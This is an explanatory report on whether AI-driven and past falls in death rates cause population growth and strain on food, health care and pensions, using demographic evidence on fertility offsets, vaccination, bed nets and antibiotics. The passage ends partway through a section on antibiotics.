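# Do large falls in death rates strain population, resources and health care?

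## What is the worry, and which ideas are needed to test it?

According to the global history *Rising life expectancy*, life expectancy at birth rose from about 30 years in 1800 to a world average of 67 in 2000, and the most common age at death moved from infancy to old age. Vaccines, clean water, antibiotics, malaria control, HIV drugs and better treatment of heart disease all contributed.

Life expectancy at birth is how long newborns would live on average if they faced a single year's death rates at every age. It does not predict how long real babies will live, because death rates will change as they grow up. Bennett (2026), in *We could soon radically extend the human lifespan. Here's why we shouldn't*, puts current life expectancy at 73 years for the world and 84 for Japan.

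Artificial intelligence (AI) may bring another large fall in death rates. AI-driven medicine means prevention, diagnosis and treatment that researchers develop, or health workers deliver, much faster because AI does a large part of the work. *From Lab Assistant to Lead Investigator*, by the biologist William Haseltine, describes an early example, Delphi-2M, a model that estimates a patient's risk of more than 1,000 conditions. Leaders of the AI industry expect far more. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes AI will double the human lifespan, according to the cardiologist Eric Topol (2026). Some people fear that success on anything like that scale would overcrowd the world, use up its resources and bankrupt its hospitals and pension funds.

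### Who holds the worry

The worry is that if deaths drop while births carry on as before, the population will grow, and every extra person needs food, energy and a home. In rich countries, most of the deaths that could still be prevented are those of old people, so the added years would come after retirement, when people pay the least tax and need the most care. A sudden medical advance would also leave couples little time to adjust the size of their families, and parliaments little time to adjust the pension age. The argument about food goes back to Thomas Malthus in 1798, and William Vogt and Paul Ehrlich took it up in the twentieth century. Max More, who opposes the overall argument, writes in *Overcoming Population Arguments to Living Longer* that advocates of life extension have heard it for over half a century.

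The philosopher Peter Singer gave this worry a precise form in a paper from the early 1990s, which Russell Blackford describes and criticises in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, IEET (2009). In Singer's scenario, as Blackford reports it, a pill taken in middle age extends the average life from 75 years to 150. The added years are good, but slightly less happy than the first 75. Resources are limited, so society must control its population with or without the pill, and with the pill only half as many people can come into existence. If each of the first 75 years scores 10 for happiness and each later year scores 9, two people living 75 years each total 1,500, while one person living 150 years totals 1,425. Singer concluded that the pill should not be developed. Blackford accepts the arithmetic but rejects comparing totals as the test, because he thinks a benevolent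 person would want whoever does live to have the best life possible. Singer stipulated that resources are limited, and neither he nor Blackford tests that premise.

Singer has since shifted his position, and supports research against ageing in *Do We Really Want to Live to Be 1,000 Years?* (2012), an article in The Moscow Times. He repeats the objection that if births continue while deaths stop, population will grow faster and make life worse for some. But he replies that fertility falls as countries develop, that later menopause would let women postpone their first child, and that new energy sources may cut emissions.

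Walter Glannon's work supports the worry about overpopulation less than his reputation suggests. *The ethical implications of living longer*, a philosopher's 2018 article for the World Economic Forum, names him beside Singer as someone who fears overpopulation, pollution and shortages. But the abstract of Glannon's own paper, *Extending the human life span* (2002), gives a different reason for caution, that tampering with the mechanisms of ageing could shift harmful mutations to earlier ages over many generations. A reply in the same journal issue, *Extending human lifespan and the precautionary paradox* (2002), treats his position as a general precautionary one. Philosophers who take overpopulation seriously often propose limiting births. In *Life Extension and Overpopulation*, Davoudpour and Davis defend such limits for people who use life extension, against the objection that no society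 could impose them.

The fear is common among the public. The Pew Research Center's *Living to 120 and Beyond* (2013) reports a telephone survey that asked 2,012 American adults about treatments that would "slow the aging process" and let the average person live to at least 120. Fifty-one percent thought this would be bad for society, and 41% thought it would be good. About two-thirds agreed that longer lives would strain natural resources, and 53% disagreed that the economy would be more productive because people could work longer.

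In the same Pew Research Center survey, 63% of people called medical advances that prolong life generally good, and only 10% saw a growing number of elderly people as a bad thing. Their unease was about extending life by several decades, an idea that 54% had never heard of before the call. Among those who had never heard of it, 56% expected harm to society, against 47% of those who had heard at least a little. The survey therefore recorded people's first reactions, which may or may not be right.

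In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The Life-Legacy Tradeoff*, Md. Ar Rafi ties the fear to AI. He argues that AI is speeding up research on ageing and that population growth will become "geometrically unsustainable" if deaths fall and births do not. Rafi proposes that people give up having children for as long as they take life-extending treatment. The post drew no comments and a negative score, so it illustrates the worry but carries no authority. Others worry more about institutions than about population size. The gerontologist Ken Dychtwald (2026), in *The longevity revolution is here*, complains that "our systems still think we die at 65", and the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026), in *The Silver Linings Of an Aging World*, calls for investment in technology and for institutions that suit longer lives.

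Others expect the opposite, that better medicine would relieve public budgets. Haseltine thinks forecasting illness could save more lives and control costs, because screening and early treatment would go to the people who need them. In an article for Deutsche Bank, the economist Andrew Scott observes that employment often starts to fall from around age 50, partly because of poor health. If people stayed well and kept working, longer lives could support growth and take pressure off public finances.

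### Four claims that evidence can test

The worry is that large falls in death rates cause four kinds of strain: lasting population growth, less food or income per person, health care running out of money or staff, and pensions becoming unaffordable. A country might suffer one of these without the others.

Whether a population keeps growing depends on births as much as deaths. Demographers measure births with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have if today's birth rates at each age applied throughout her life. Bennett notes that Japan's rate is close to one, down from above two in the 1960s. Replacement fertility is the rate at which a generation exactly replaces itself, about 2.1 where few people die young and higher elsewhere.

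The net reproduction rate combines fertility and mortality. It is the average number of daughters per woman after allowing for deaths before and during the childbearing years, and a rate above 1 means growth in the long run. In a country where women have five children, about 2.4 of them are girls. If 60% of girls survive to have children of their own, the rate is about 1.5. If 95% do, it is 2.3, which means very rapid growth. Where women have only 1.5 children, or 0.73 daughters, the rate is 0.73 even if every girl survives. Rafi's geometric growth therefore needs high fertility as well as low mortality, unless treatment also lengthened the childbearing years and people used them to have more children.

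Parents may also respond to lower child mortality by having fewer children. The fertility offset is the reduction in births for each child death averted. If couples have six fewer births for every ten children saved, the offset is 0.6 and four extra people remain. If the offset is above 1, saving children makes the population smaller than it would have been. Growth would be lasting if, decades after deaths fell, the population were still rising further above the path it would otherwise have followed. An offset near or above 1, or a population that settles at a new level, would be evidence against lasting growth.

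Population growth alone proves little, because a population can keep growing or shrinking after fertility changes, owing to its existing age structure. This is called population momentum. For example, a country might have 300 children, 200 parents and 100 grandparents when fertility suddenly drops to replacement level. The 300 children still grow up and have 300 children of their own. Two generations later, the population has risen from 600 to 900 with no further change in medicine.

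The claim about food and income concerns amounts per person. If a country's population grows by 20% and its output by 10%, output per person falls by about 8%. The claim would be supported if places where disease control saved the most lives then fell behind similar places in food or income per person. It fails if output and harvests kept pace with population, though damage to forests, fisheries or the climate would have to be measured separately.

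For health care, the question is whether people spend the added years healthy or ill. Compression of morbidity means that illness and disability take up a shorter period before death. Someone who would have been ill from 70 until death at 80, but is instead ill from 80 until death at 85, lives five years longer and is ill for five fewer. Expansion of morbidity means that this period gets longer, as it would if the same person were ill from 70 to 85. Scott, in the IMF's *The Longevity Dividend* (2025), argues that expansion is under way, since healthy life expectancy has grown more slowly than life expectancy as a whole, and chronic diseases now make up 60% of the world's disease burden. But healthy years can increase along with unhealthy ones. Mackenbach (2021), in *The rise and fall of diseases*, points out that Europeans also spend far more years in good health than their ancestors did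 in the nineteenth century.

Rising health spending is poor evidence by itself that falling death rates strain health care, because richer countries choose to buy more care. The worry is better supported if spending or the need for nurses rises because survivors live on with costly illnesses. It is weakened if hospitals can close wards and free staff once a disease is defeated.

Pensions depend on the balance between workers and retired people. This is usually measured by the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 and over per 100 people of working age. A town with 60 people of working age and 20 aged 65 and over has a ratio of 33. The World Economic Forum's *How a longevity economy can make growth work for every generation* (2025) warns that governments designed their pension systems for roughly ten years of retirement, and that this could double if the retirement age stays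 around 65. *Actuaries vs. Eternity* (2025) argues that insurers' and pension funds' models lag behind AI-assisted research on ageing.

The Forum's warning is conditional, which matters because a high ratio shows pressure on pensions, not that they are unpayable. A high ratio can also result as easily from few births as from long lives. To call pensions unpayable, one would have to show that no bearable mix of later retirement, higher contributions and lower benefits could balance pension income and spending. Some countries have made such changes and kept paying pensions, which is evidence against that claim.

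### How deaths and births fell in the past

Most countries have gone through, or are going through, the demographic transition, a shift from high death and birth rates to low ones in which death rates usually fall first and the population grows in between. *The Changing Disease-Scape in the Third Epidemiological Transition* credits the idea to Thompson, with later work by Notestein and Davis. A population with 40 births and 40 deaths a year per 1,000 people stays the same size. If deaths fall to 20, it grows by 2% a year, enough to double in 35 years. Growth slows only when births fall too, and in the West they began to fall several decades after deaths did.

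The epidemiological transition describes the same history by cause of death, as a shift from infections, mostly in the young, to chronic diseases, mostly in the old. Abdel Omran, an Egyptian-born epidemiologist, described it in 1971. According to *An inflection point in global public health*, a commitment to lowering world fertility drove his career, so the theory grew partly out of concern about population.

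Omran distinguished three ages. In the "Age of Pestilence and Famine", as *Epidemiological Transition* quotes him, mortality was high and fluctuating, which prevented sustained population growth. Life expectancy was between 20 and 40 years, and in his model of the West, children under five accounted for a third of all deaths. In the age of receding pandemics, epidemics became rarer and life expectancy passed 40. Population grew so fast because the lives saved were mainly those of children under 15 and women of childbearing age. In the age of "degenerative and man-made diseases", life expectancy passed 70 and at least 70% of deaths came after age 50. Heart disease, cancer and stroke became the main causes of death.

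Deaths from heart disease began to fall in many rich countries just as Omran published his theory. Olshansky and Ault added a fourth stage to account for this, the age of delayed degenerative diseases. *The evolution of disease* summarises this stage as a shift of chronic disease to the elderly while life expectancy keeps rising. The lives saved in this stage were mostly those of people in middle and old age.

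Historians dispute much of the theory. John Caldwell, in *Population health in transition*, agrees that death rates fell fastest among children, but objects that Omran played down medical science. The twentieth century accounts for 66% of the fall in mortality in England and Wales between 1800 and 1971, and Caldwell thinks the control of infection probably explains much of that. Mackenbach found that 34 of 43 health problems in Europe rose and then fell, each at its own time, and he doubts that there was a single transition. The critics largely do not dispute Omran's account of the order in which death rates fell at different ages, which matters more for testing the worry than his labels do.

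### What the past can tell about AI-driven medicine

Past declines in death rates are the only cases in which millions of people who would have died survived and researchers could observe the effects for decades. *Future Directions in Aging Research*, written in the twentieth century, proposed judging the effects of curing the two leading causes of death by looking at what happened early in that century, when life expectancy rose by a similar amount.

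Similar gains in life expectancy can, however, come from very different changes. Saving 14 newborns in every 1,000, each of whom goes on to live 70 years, adds about one year to life expectancy. So does giving all 1,000 people one more year at the age of 80. The saved newborns will grow up to work and have children, whereas the 80-year-olds will mostly draw pensions. One way an AI-driven decline in death rates could differ from earlier ones is therefore in the age at which medicine saves lives. According to Singer's article for The Moscow Times, ageing is the ultimate cause of 90% of deaths in developed countries. In poor countries, malaria, measles and diarrhoea still kill children. The same technology could repeat the old pattern of saving children in poor countries while mainly extending old people's lives in developed ones.

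Two kinds of advance against the diseases of old age need to be considered separately. A cause-elimination estimate is the amount life expectancy would rise if one cause of death disappeared and all others stayed the same. The gain is smaller than most people guess. An adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years, so removing a disease behind a quarter of deaths at every age would lower a person's risk only to that of someone about three years younger. Singer repeats a point made by Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for research against ageing, that people spared one disease of old age soon die of another.

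Slowed ageing means that the risk of death and disease rises more slowly with age. If the risk doubled every ten years from the age of 30, instead of every eight, an 80-year-old would face the same risk as a 70-year-old does today. That would affect every disease of old age at once, and might postpone retirement as well as death.

Speed is another difference. Dutch life expectancy took about 150 years to rise from 40 to 80, according to Mackenbach, so families and governments had generations to adapt. The fastest reversal in his account was that of AIDS, with deaths in many European countries peaking less than 15 years after the epidemic began. AI might produce several reversals this fast at the same time.

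Fertility is also lower now, which weakens the fear of overcrowding. When antibiotics and insecticides reached poor countries in the 1940s and 1950s, women there commonly had five or six children. The world average is now close to replacement level, and fertility in much of Europe and East Asia is well below it. Saving lives in those countries would slow or postpone population decline while raising the share of old people.

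## How much larger does a population become when fewer people die?

If one million babies are born in a country every year and everyone lives to exactly 80, the country has one million people at each age from 0 to 79, or 80 million in all. One million people also die each year, so the population stays the same size. Even when people die at different ages, if births and death rates are constant and nobody migrates, the population settles at the number of births per year multiplied by life expectancy.

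Suppose a new treatment then lets everyone live to 120. For 40 years nobody dies, and the population grows by one million a year. After that, the oldest people reach 120 and deaths return to one million a year. The population is now 120 million, which is a big increase of 50%, but it stops growing because the treatment only postponed deaths.

Each further rise in life expectancy would increase the population again. Over the twentieth century, the highest female life expectancy in the world rose by three months a year, according to Muszyńska and Rau's *Falling Short of Highest Life Expectancy*. If life expectancy in the imaginary country kept rising at that pace, its population would grow by about 250,000 people a year, or 0.3%.

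### One-off growth and compounding growth

Births stay constant only if each generation exactly replaces itself. With a net reproduction rate of 1.2, each generation is 20% larger than the one before. The table compares the two kinds of growth, in millions of people, for a country that starts with 80 million and has 30 years between generations.

| Years from the start | Life expectancy rises from 80 to 120, births stay constant | Life expectancy stays at 80, net reproduction rate is 1.2 |
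|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 80 |
| 30 | 110 | 96 |
| 60 | 120 | 115 |
| 150 | 120 | 199 |
| 300 | 120 | 495 |

The population with longer lives grows faster at first, but the two are almost the same size after 60 years. It stops growing after about 40 years, while the other reaches about six times its original size after 300 years, or ten generations. A very large rise in life expectancy could therefore affect population size considerably over the next half-century, but over several centuries fertility determines how large a population becomes.

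Maurer (2016), who argues for longevity research in *Longevity = Overpopulation*, compares two populations that each start with 1,000 people and have their children at age 20. In the first, nobody dies and women have two children each. In the second, people die at 80 and women have 2.5 children each. After 500 years, the first population has 26,000 people and the second has at least 780,000. After 1,000 years, they have 51,000 and 206 million. The arithmetic is right, although no real population could keep up either pattern for so long. The first population grows without limit, but only by the same number of people each generation, whereas the extra half a child makes each generation of the second a quarter larger than the last.

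### Why the age of the people saved matters

Saving a child can add descendants to the population as well as the child. A treatment that saves 1,000 women aged 75, each of whom lives ten more years, raises the population by 1,000 only for those ten years. One that saves 1,000 baby girls raises it by 1,000 for most of a lifetime, and the girls go on to have children of their own. If women in that country leave 1.5 daughters each, the girls will have 1,500 daughters, 2,250 granddaughters and 3,375 great-granddaughters, along with a similar number of boys. If women leave only 0.7 daughters each, the numbers are 700, 490 and 343, and they continue to fall slowly toward zero.

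The same point follows from the formula that demographers use for the growth rate a population approaches if its birth and death rates stay the same. Vogl (2026), in *Controversy and Consensus on the Demographic Transition*, gives a version equivalent to this:

r ≈ ln(p × s × F) / T

Here r is the yearly growth rate, p is the share of babies who are girls, s is a girl's chance of surviving to the average age of childbearing, F is the total fertility rate and T is the length of a generation. The product in the brackets is approximately the net reproduction rate. The formula leaves out survival beyond the childbearing years, because keeping old people alive makes a population larger without changing its long-run growth rate.

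In the earlier example of a country where women have five children, raising girls' survival from 60% to 95% speeds up population growth from 1.3% a year to 2.9%, if a generation lasts 29 years. The population then doubles in 24 years instead of 53. This effect is limited because survival cannot exceed 100%. Where 99% of girls already live to childbearing age, preventing every remaining death before that age would raise annual growth by only about 0.03 percentage points.

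Vogl also calculates how far fertility must fall to stop lower mortality from speeding up population growth. In populations with a life expectancy below 70, survival to childbearing age rises almost in proportion to life expectancy, so fertility must fall by 18% if life expectancy rises by 25%, and by almost half if life expectancy doubles. These figures apply to a rise from 30 years to 60. They would greatly overstate the effect of a rise from 80 to 120, because nearly all the added years would come after people had finished having children.

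### How many Americans owe their lives to falling mortality

American life expectancy rose from 47.3 years in 1900 to 75.7 in 1994. White and Preston (1996), in *How Many Americans Are Alive Because of Twentieth-Century Improvements in Mortality?*, calculated how much that rise enlarged the population. They projected the 1900 population forward to 2000 in five-year steps, using actual birth rates and immigration but keeping death rates at their 1900 level. The projection ended at 139 million people, compared with 276 million with the actual fall in mortality, so about half of all Americans were alive because death rates had fallen.

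White and Preston then identified the people whom lower mortality had saved in each five-year period, and followed them and their children forward to 2000 to count survivors and descendants separately. They found that without the fall in mortality, about a quarter of the population in 2000 would have been born but died by then. Another quarter would never have been born, because a parent or earlier ancestor would have died before having children. The survivors were concentrated at ages above 75, and the descendants at ages below 30. Because lower mortality added people at both ends of life, it raised the average age of the population by only 0.8 years.

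Falls in mortality among children and in the first half of the century added the most to the population. Lower mortality below age 15 accounted for 67% of the difference between the two populations. When White and Preston instead held death rates at their 1950 level, they found that the population in 2000 would have been 94% of its actual size. All the progress of the second half of the century, including the large fall in deaths from heart disease, therefore enlarged the population by only about 6%.

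Muszyńska and Rau repeated the exercise and got a similar total of 145 million extra people. They also calculated how many fewer Americans there would have been if mortality had stopped improving in 1920, 1940, 1960 or 1980. Subtracting each result from the one before gives the approximate contribution of each 20-year period.

| Period | Rise in life expectancy (years) | Extra Americans alive in 2000 (millions) | Extra people for each year of life expectancy gained (millions) |
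|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1920 | 6.3 | 44 | 6.9 |
| 1920–1940 | 9.2 | 64 | 7.0 |
| 1940–1960 | 6.7 | 25 | 3.8 |
| 1960–1980 | 4.0 | 8 | 2.0 |
| 1980–2000 | 3.2 | 4 | 1.3 |

A year of life expectancy gained before 1940 added more than five times as many people as a year gained after 1980. This is partly because children saved in 1910 had great-grandchildren by 2000, while those saved in 1990 were still at school. The rest of the difference arose because the later gains went increasingly to older people who had already had their children.

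Muszyńska and Rau mainly estimated how many more Americans there would have been if the United States had always matched the country with the world's highest life expectancy. They found there would have been 66 million more, 68% of them descendants. Descendants would have made up 98% of the extra children under five and none of the extra people over 75.

With the death rates of 1900, the population of the United States would still have grown from about 80 million in the first years of the century to 139 million. Lower mortality accounts for roughly 70% of the actual increase. *We owe more to clean living than we thought*, in The Pennsylvania Gazette, gives Preston's view that lower mortality enlarged the population far more than immigration did.

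Both pairs of researchers assumed that birth rates would have been the same whatever the death rates, which probably makes their estimates of the added population too high. If parents who lost more children had gone on to have more, the population with 1900 death rates would have been larger than 139 million. How much larger depends on the fertility offset, which the American projections cannot measure.

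### World population growth since 1950

The world's population began to grow faster even though people were having fewer children, because many more of those children lived. Hejkal, Ravikumar and Vandenbroucke (2024) point out in *Technology Adoption, Mortality, and Population Dynamics* that yearly births fell from 4% of the world's population before 1850 to 3% after 1950, while population growth rose from 0.5% a year to 1.8%. Since growth is births minus deaths, yearly deaths must have fallen from about 3.5% of the population to 1.2%.

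Heuveline (1999), in *The Global and Regional Impact of Mortality and Fertility Transitions, 1950–2000*, separated the effects of changes in mortality and fertility on the world's population, which rose from 2.5 billion to 6 billion over that period. He found that a quarter of the people alive in 2000, about 1.5 billion, would not have been alive without the improvements in mortality since 1950. The population would otherwise have grown by about 2 billion instead of 3.5 billion, so the improvements account for roughly two-fifths of the growth.

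Heuveline also found that falling fertility reduced the population in 2000 by almost exactly as much as falling mortality increased it. If birth and death rates had both stayed at their mid-century levels, the population in 2000 would have differed by less than 1%. But death rates in 1950 were already far below those of the nineteenth century, and births exceeded deaths by enough to bring the population to 6 billion by 2000 with no further change in either rate. An estimate that starts in 1950 leaves out the effect of that earlier fall in death rates, and so understates how much of the growth came from lower mortality.

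Heuveline rejects the idea that the near-perfect balance is a sign that populations regulate themselves, because he expected the effect of lower fertility to overtake that of lower mortality soon after 2000, and because the balance did not hold in each region.

Later figures support his forecast. The DHS Program's *Lower Fertility Rates Key to Slower Population Growth* (2022) reports that the world had 3.7 billion people in 1970 and would have had over 11 billion in 2020 if the birth and death rates of the late 1960s had continued. It actually had nearly 7.8 billion. The fall in death rates over those 50 years would by itself have pushed the total even higher than 11 billion, but the total fertility rate halved, from 4.93 to 2.47, which had a much larger effect.

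### How much did vaccination add?

Vaccination is a useful test because it is among the most successful medical programmes in history and nearly everyone it saved was a small child. The World Health Organization began its worldwide immunisation programme in 1974. *Contribution of vaccination to improved survival and health* (Shattock, Johnson and colleagues, 2024) combined models of 14 diseases and estimated that vaccines prevented 154 million deaths over the next 50 years, including 146 million among children under five. Measles vaccine prevented 94 million of the total.

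World population grew by about 4.1 billion between 1970 and 2020, a period of the same length that began four years earlier. The 154 million people saved by vaccination equal just under 4% of that growth. Even if all of them were still alive, vaccination would have added about 3 million people a year to a population growing by about 80 million a year.

Shattock and colleagues counted the deaths that vaccines prevented but did not estimate how large the population would have been without vaccines. When they compared infant death rates with and without vaccination, they assumed the same number of infants in both cases, so the comparison leaves out any children born to people whom vaccines saved.

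As a rough calculation, suppose that 60 million of the people saved had passed the age of 30 by 2024, and that the women among them had four children each, or two for every person saved. Those children would add 120 million people, bringing the total to about 270 million, or 7% of world population growth. Grandchildren would raise the total. Deaths from other causes would lower it, and it would also be lower if parents had fewer children once more of their children survived.

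Even counting descendants, 7% is far below Heuveline's estimate of a quarter of the world's population, partly because his estimate covers every cause of lower mortality since 1950, at all ages. Shattock and colleagues credit vaccines with 40% of the fall in infant mortality since 1974, and they leave out the eradication of smallpox. Most of the population growth since 1974 came from children whose parents would have been alive without vaccines. Vaccination on its own was a minor cause of growth in that period.

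### The fertility conditions behind past growth

Falls in mortality caused much of the population growth of the past two centuries. This happened where women were having far more children than replacement required, and where birth rates stayed high for decades after death rates began to fall.

Vogl uses Sweden's national birth and death statistics, the oldest in the world, to trace the whole transition. Before it began, Swedish women had about 4.5 children each. Death rates began to fall around 1800, but the total fertility rate did not begin its lasting decline until 1880. In the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, births exceeded deaths by roughly 50,000 a year. By about 1918, the falling birth rate had brought population growth, excluding migration, back to its average rate before 1800. Life expectancy kept rising, from 52 years in 1900 to 80 in 2000, yet by the end of the century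 births and deaths were almost equal.

Growth was faster in Asia, Africa and Latin America, where most countries started their transitions with six or more children per woman. Vogl finds that births exceeded deaths by more than 2.5% of the population a year in every major region outside the West at some point after 1950. World population growth peaked in the 1960s at just over 2% a year, then slowed as fertility fell, even though life expectancy kept rising.

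*The role of mortality in fertility transition studies* (Skirbekk and Spoorenberg, 2025) measures how close the world is to replacement level, where each generation is only as large as the one before. It uses a version of the net reproduction rate that counts sons as well as daughters, so replacement is about two instead of one. The world rate fell from 3.36 in 1950 to 2.13 in 2023. If fertility had stayed at its 1950 level, better survival would have raised the rate by 1.23, to about 4.6.

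In Middle and Western Africa, better survival since 1950 has still outweighed the fall in births. Skirbekk and Spoorenberg identify seven countries where the number of surviving children per woman has not yet clearly begun to fall: Angola, the Central African Republic, Chad, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Mali, Mozambique and Somalia. Together they have 3% of the world's people. Angola's population has grown more than fivefold since 1950. In countries like these, saving more children would speed up population growth unless parents had fewer children in response.

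## Do families have fewer children when more children survive?

Donors sometimes ask whether giving African families mosquito nets will lead to overpopulation. A common reply is that saving children slows population growth, because parents who expect their children to live have fewer of them. Charity evaluator GiveWell's 2014 post *David Roodman’s draft writeup on the mortality-fertility connection* traces this reply to the Swedish statistician Hans Rosling and the Gates Foundation. It also raises the possibility that births and child deaths fall together only because both fall as countries develop.

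For the reply to be right, the fertility offset must be above 1, with more than one birth fewer for each child death averted.

### How a child's death can lead to more births

Breastfeeding suppresses ovulation, so a nursing mother is unlikely to conceive for some months. If her baby dies, she stops nursing and can become pregnant sooner, whether or not she wants another child. Suppose births normally come 30 months apart and a newborn's death shortens the gap by 10 months. The mother gains time for about a third of another birth, so saving the baby would produce an offset of about 0.33. A child's death after weaning does not have this effect.

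Couples who want a certain number of children may also replace a child they lose. If a couple wants three living children and one dies, they have a fourth. If every couple does this, each death averted means one fewer birth, and the number of surviving children stays the same. Births fall by less if some mothers are too old to have another child, and they don't fall at all if couples would have kept having children whether or not one died.

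Parents may also have extra children as insurance against deaths they expect. According to *The impact of life-saving interventions on fertility* (Roodman 2014), 29% of children in developing countries died before age 15 in the early 1950s, and 8% did in 2005–10. A couple who want to be at least 95% sure of two surviving children need five births at the earlier death rate, of whom 1.45 die on average, and three at the later rate, of whom 0.24 die. They have two fewer births for 1.21 fewer deaths, an offset of about 1.7, and end up with fewer surviving children on average. Neither breastfeeding nor replacement could push the offset above 1 in this way.

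### Why comparisons between countries mislead

GiveWell commissioned David Roodman, an independent researcher, to review the evidence. He starts with the long-run trend in developing countries. Between the early 1950s and 2005–10, births per woman fell from 6.1 to 2.7, and the number of those children who died before 15 fell from 1.8 to 0.21. Births therefore fell about twice as much as deaths. Comparing different countries in 1990 gives a higher ratio, about four to one. Taken literally, both figures mean that saving children makes populations smaller.

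Roodman gives several reasons why births and child deaths could rise and fall together even if fewer deaths did not lead to fewer births. A woman with eight children will lose more children on average than a woman with two, even if each child faces the same risk of dying. Having children at a very young age or close together also increases the risk to each child. Education, higher incomes and well-run governments reduce both births and deaths.

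Economists have tried to get around this by finding something that affects child deaths but has no other connection with births. T. Paul Schultz used the number of calories available per person, and two other teams used how well a country's climate suits malaria. But malarial countries are mostly tropical and poor, and they differ from other countries in many ways that could affect family size. The table shows the main estimates in the review.

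| What researchers compared | Births avoided per death averted |
|---|---|
| Developing countries, 1972–89, using calorie supply | 5 |
| 85 countries, 1960–2000, using malaria climate and geography | 3 |
| 138 developing countries, 1960–2004, using malaria climate | 2 |
| 70 countries followed over time, 1870–2000 | 2–4 |
| 20 mostly rich countries followed over time, 1900–99 | 0.8 |
| Families in Uttar Pradesh, India, 1963–99 | 0.37–0.52 |
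| Families in northern Ghana, 1993–2003 | 0 |

Roodman trusts the last three rows most, although each has weaknesses. The study of 20 countries found that after an unexpected change in the death rate, the birth rate moved in the same direction by up to 80% as much over about a generation. But the study counts deaths at all ages, and it doesn't show that the change in deaths caused the change in births, only that one followed the other.

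The Indian study used the birth histories of 7,300 families. Mothers who lost a newborn were more likely to have another child, and had it sooner, which accounts for the lower figure of 0.37. The higher figure also reflects that families and villages with more deaths tend to have more births. Parents there could be having extra children in case some die, but the pattern could equally result from bad clinics. The Ghanaian result, from 43,000 women, fits a place where couples did not limit their families, but it comes from an unfinished three-page paper.

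A study of 8,000 women in Matlab, Bangladesh, separated the mechanisms by looking at which child died and when. If a woman's newest baby died, her monthly chance of becoming pregnant rose about 60-fold. If an older child died after that baby's birth, so that she could go on nursing, the chance rose sixfold. If the older child died before the baby's birth, which might make parents expect further losses, it rose 3.5-fold. This suggests that breastfeeding suppresses conception very strongly in the short term. However, women who would lose a child only after their next pregnancy also conceived almost ten times as fast. Those deaths came too late to cause the pregnancies, so poverty or something else must have raised both births and deaths in these families.

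### How large is the offset?

Roodman concludes that the offset rarely exceeds 1 and depends mainly on whether couples control their family size. Where women have about two children or are moving toward that number, he expects nearly one fewer birth for each child saved. In countries such as Niger and Mali, where few couples appeared to limit births, he considers 0.5 or 0.33 more plausible. The table applies these offsets to 1,000 child deaths averted.

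| Offset | Births that do not happen | Extra people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.33 | 330 | 670 |

Some of the saved children will die of something else before they grow up, but some of the children who are never born would also have died young, and the two corrections roughly cancel. The extra people will also have children of their own, and the offset from fewer births is lowest in the countries where women have the most children.

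The same arithmetic applies to the 146 million deaths of young children that vaccines prevented over 50 years. Before counting descendants, an offset of 0.5 would reduce the number of extra people to 73 million, and one of 0.33 would reduce it to 98 million. Any offset would also reduce White and Preston's estimate for the United States.

These offsets are partly a matter of judgement. Roodman writes that no study he reviewed is both directly relevant and beyond challenge. His figure of nearly 1 rests largely on the study of 20 countries and on the reasoning that couples who plan for two children will replace one they lose. Older studies, which he cites but did not check, disagree. In Brazil, the estimated chance that a mother would replace a lost child was 0.44 for women with no schooling and 0.98 for those with five or more years. But a study of American families in the late 1960s, most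 of whom could control their fertility, estimated replacement at only about 0.2.

GiveWell concluded from the review that saving lives probably speeds up population growth somewhat where contraception is hard to get and nothing else improves. Supplying contraceptives may not be enough to change this. *The Negligible Effect of Free Contraception on Fertility* reports an experiment in Burkina Faso in which making contraception free hardly changed the number of births. Couples who want large families may not use contraception to have fewer children.

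### Bed nets in sub-Saharan Africa

Insecticide-treated mosquito nets provide a better test than comparisons between countries, because they spread suddenly and for reasons unrelated to family size. In the average region, the share of people using nets rose from zero to about 15% within a year. Wilde, Apouey and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Antimalarial Campaigns on Child Mortality and Fertility in Sub-Saharan Africa*, found that neither the timing nor the number of nets depended on how much malaria a region had. They combined the birth histories of 833,246 women in 35 countries with maps of malaria and net use to test whether deaths and births changed more where malaria had been common and many people began using nets.

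In a region with average malaria where half the people came to use nets, a child's estimated risk of dying before age five fell from 10.5% to 9.3%. But the total fertility rate rose by 0.71 children per woman, from a base of 5.12.

Wilde and colleagues followed the effect on births year by year and found that the rise lasted only one to three years, after which the effect became negative. A permanent rise would have added far more to population growth than the lives saved, because with about five births per woman, a fall of 1.2 percentage points in child mortality prevents only about 0.06 deaths per woman, less than a tenth of the increase in births.

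One explanation is that women had the same number of children but had them earlier, while conditions were good. Another is that better health made it easier to conceive. Women also reported more sexual activity, even though they used more contraception and fewer of them wanted another child. The later fall might have happened because the nets had worn out, which usually takes about three years. Nobody can tell which explanation is right until the women have finished having children, so the study does not give a lifetime offset.

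Differences between families suggest that parents responded to better survival. Among mothers who had not completed primary school, child deaths before age five fell by 16.6% and fertility rose by 0.34 births. Among better-educated mothers, these deaths fell by only 4.5% and fertility rose by 0.99 births. Wilde and colleagues suggest that better health raised fertility in both groups, but that less-educated women, whose children benefited most, had less need for extra births.

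Births also rose in Sri Lanka after a campaign against malaria began in 1947, according to a study that Roodman finds convincing. The increase was clearest for first births, which fits the medical evidence that malaria is especially likely to cause miscarriage or stillbirth in a first pregnancy. A programme that saves children can therefore raise the number of births for a time by making women healthier, even if parents want fewer children.

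### Antibiotics in the United States

The first antibiotics, called sulfa drugs, reached American patients in 1937. They worked against pneumonia, which caused 17% of infant deaths, but not against other major diseases such as tuberculosis. The drugs could therefore help most in the states with the most pneumonia. *Fertility and Labor Market Responses to Reductions in Mortality* (Bhalotra, Venkataramani and Walther, 2022) uses census records to compare births in these states and others between 1930 and 1943.

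A woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by 0.6 percentage points, or 6.9%, when pneumonia mortality fell by as much as the gap between a state a quarter of the way from the top of the mortality ranking and one a quarter of the way from the bottom. In later censuses, mothers still of childbearing age had 0.18 fewer children on average after a fall of this size, compared with a mean of 2.61, and the share of women without children was 4.6 percentage points higher. The effect on childlessness was about two-thirds smaller among women aged 40 to 50, which implies that many of the younger childless women had only delayed having children.

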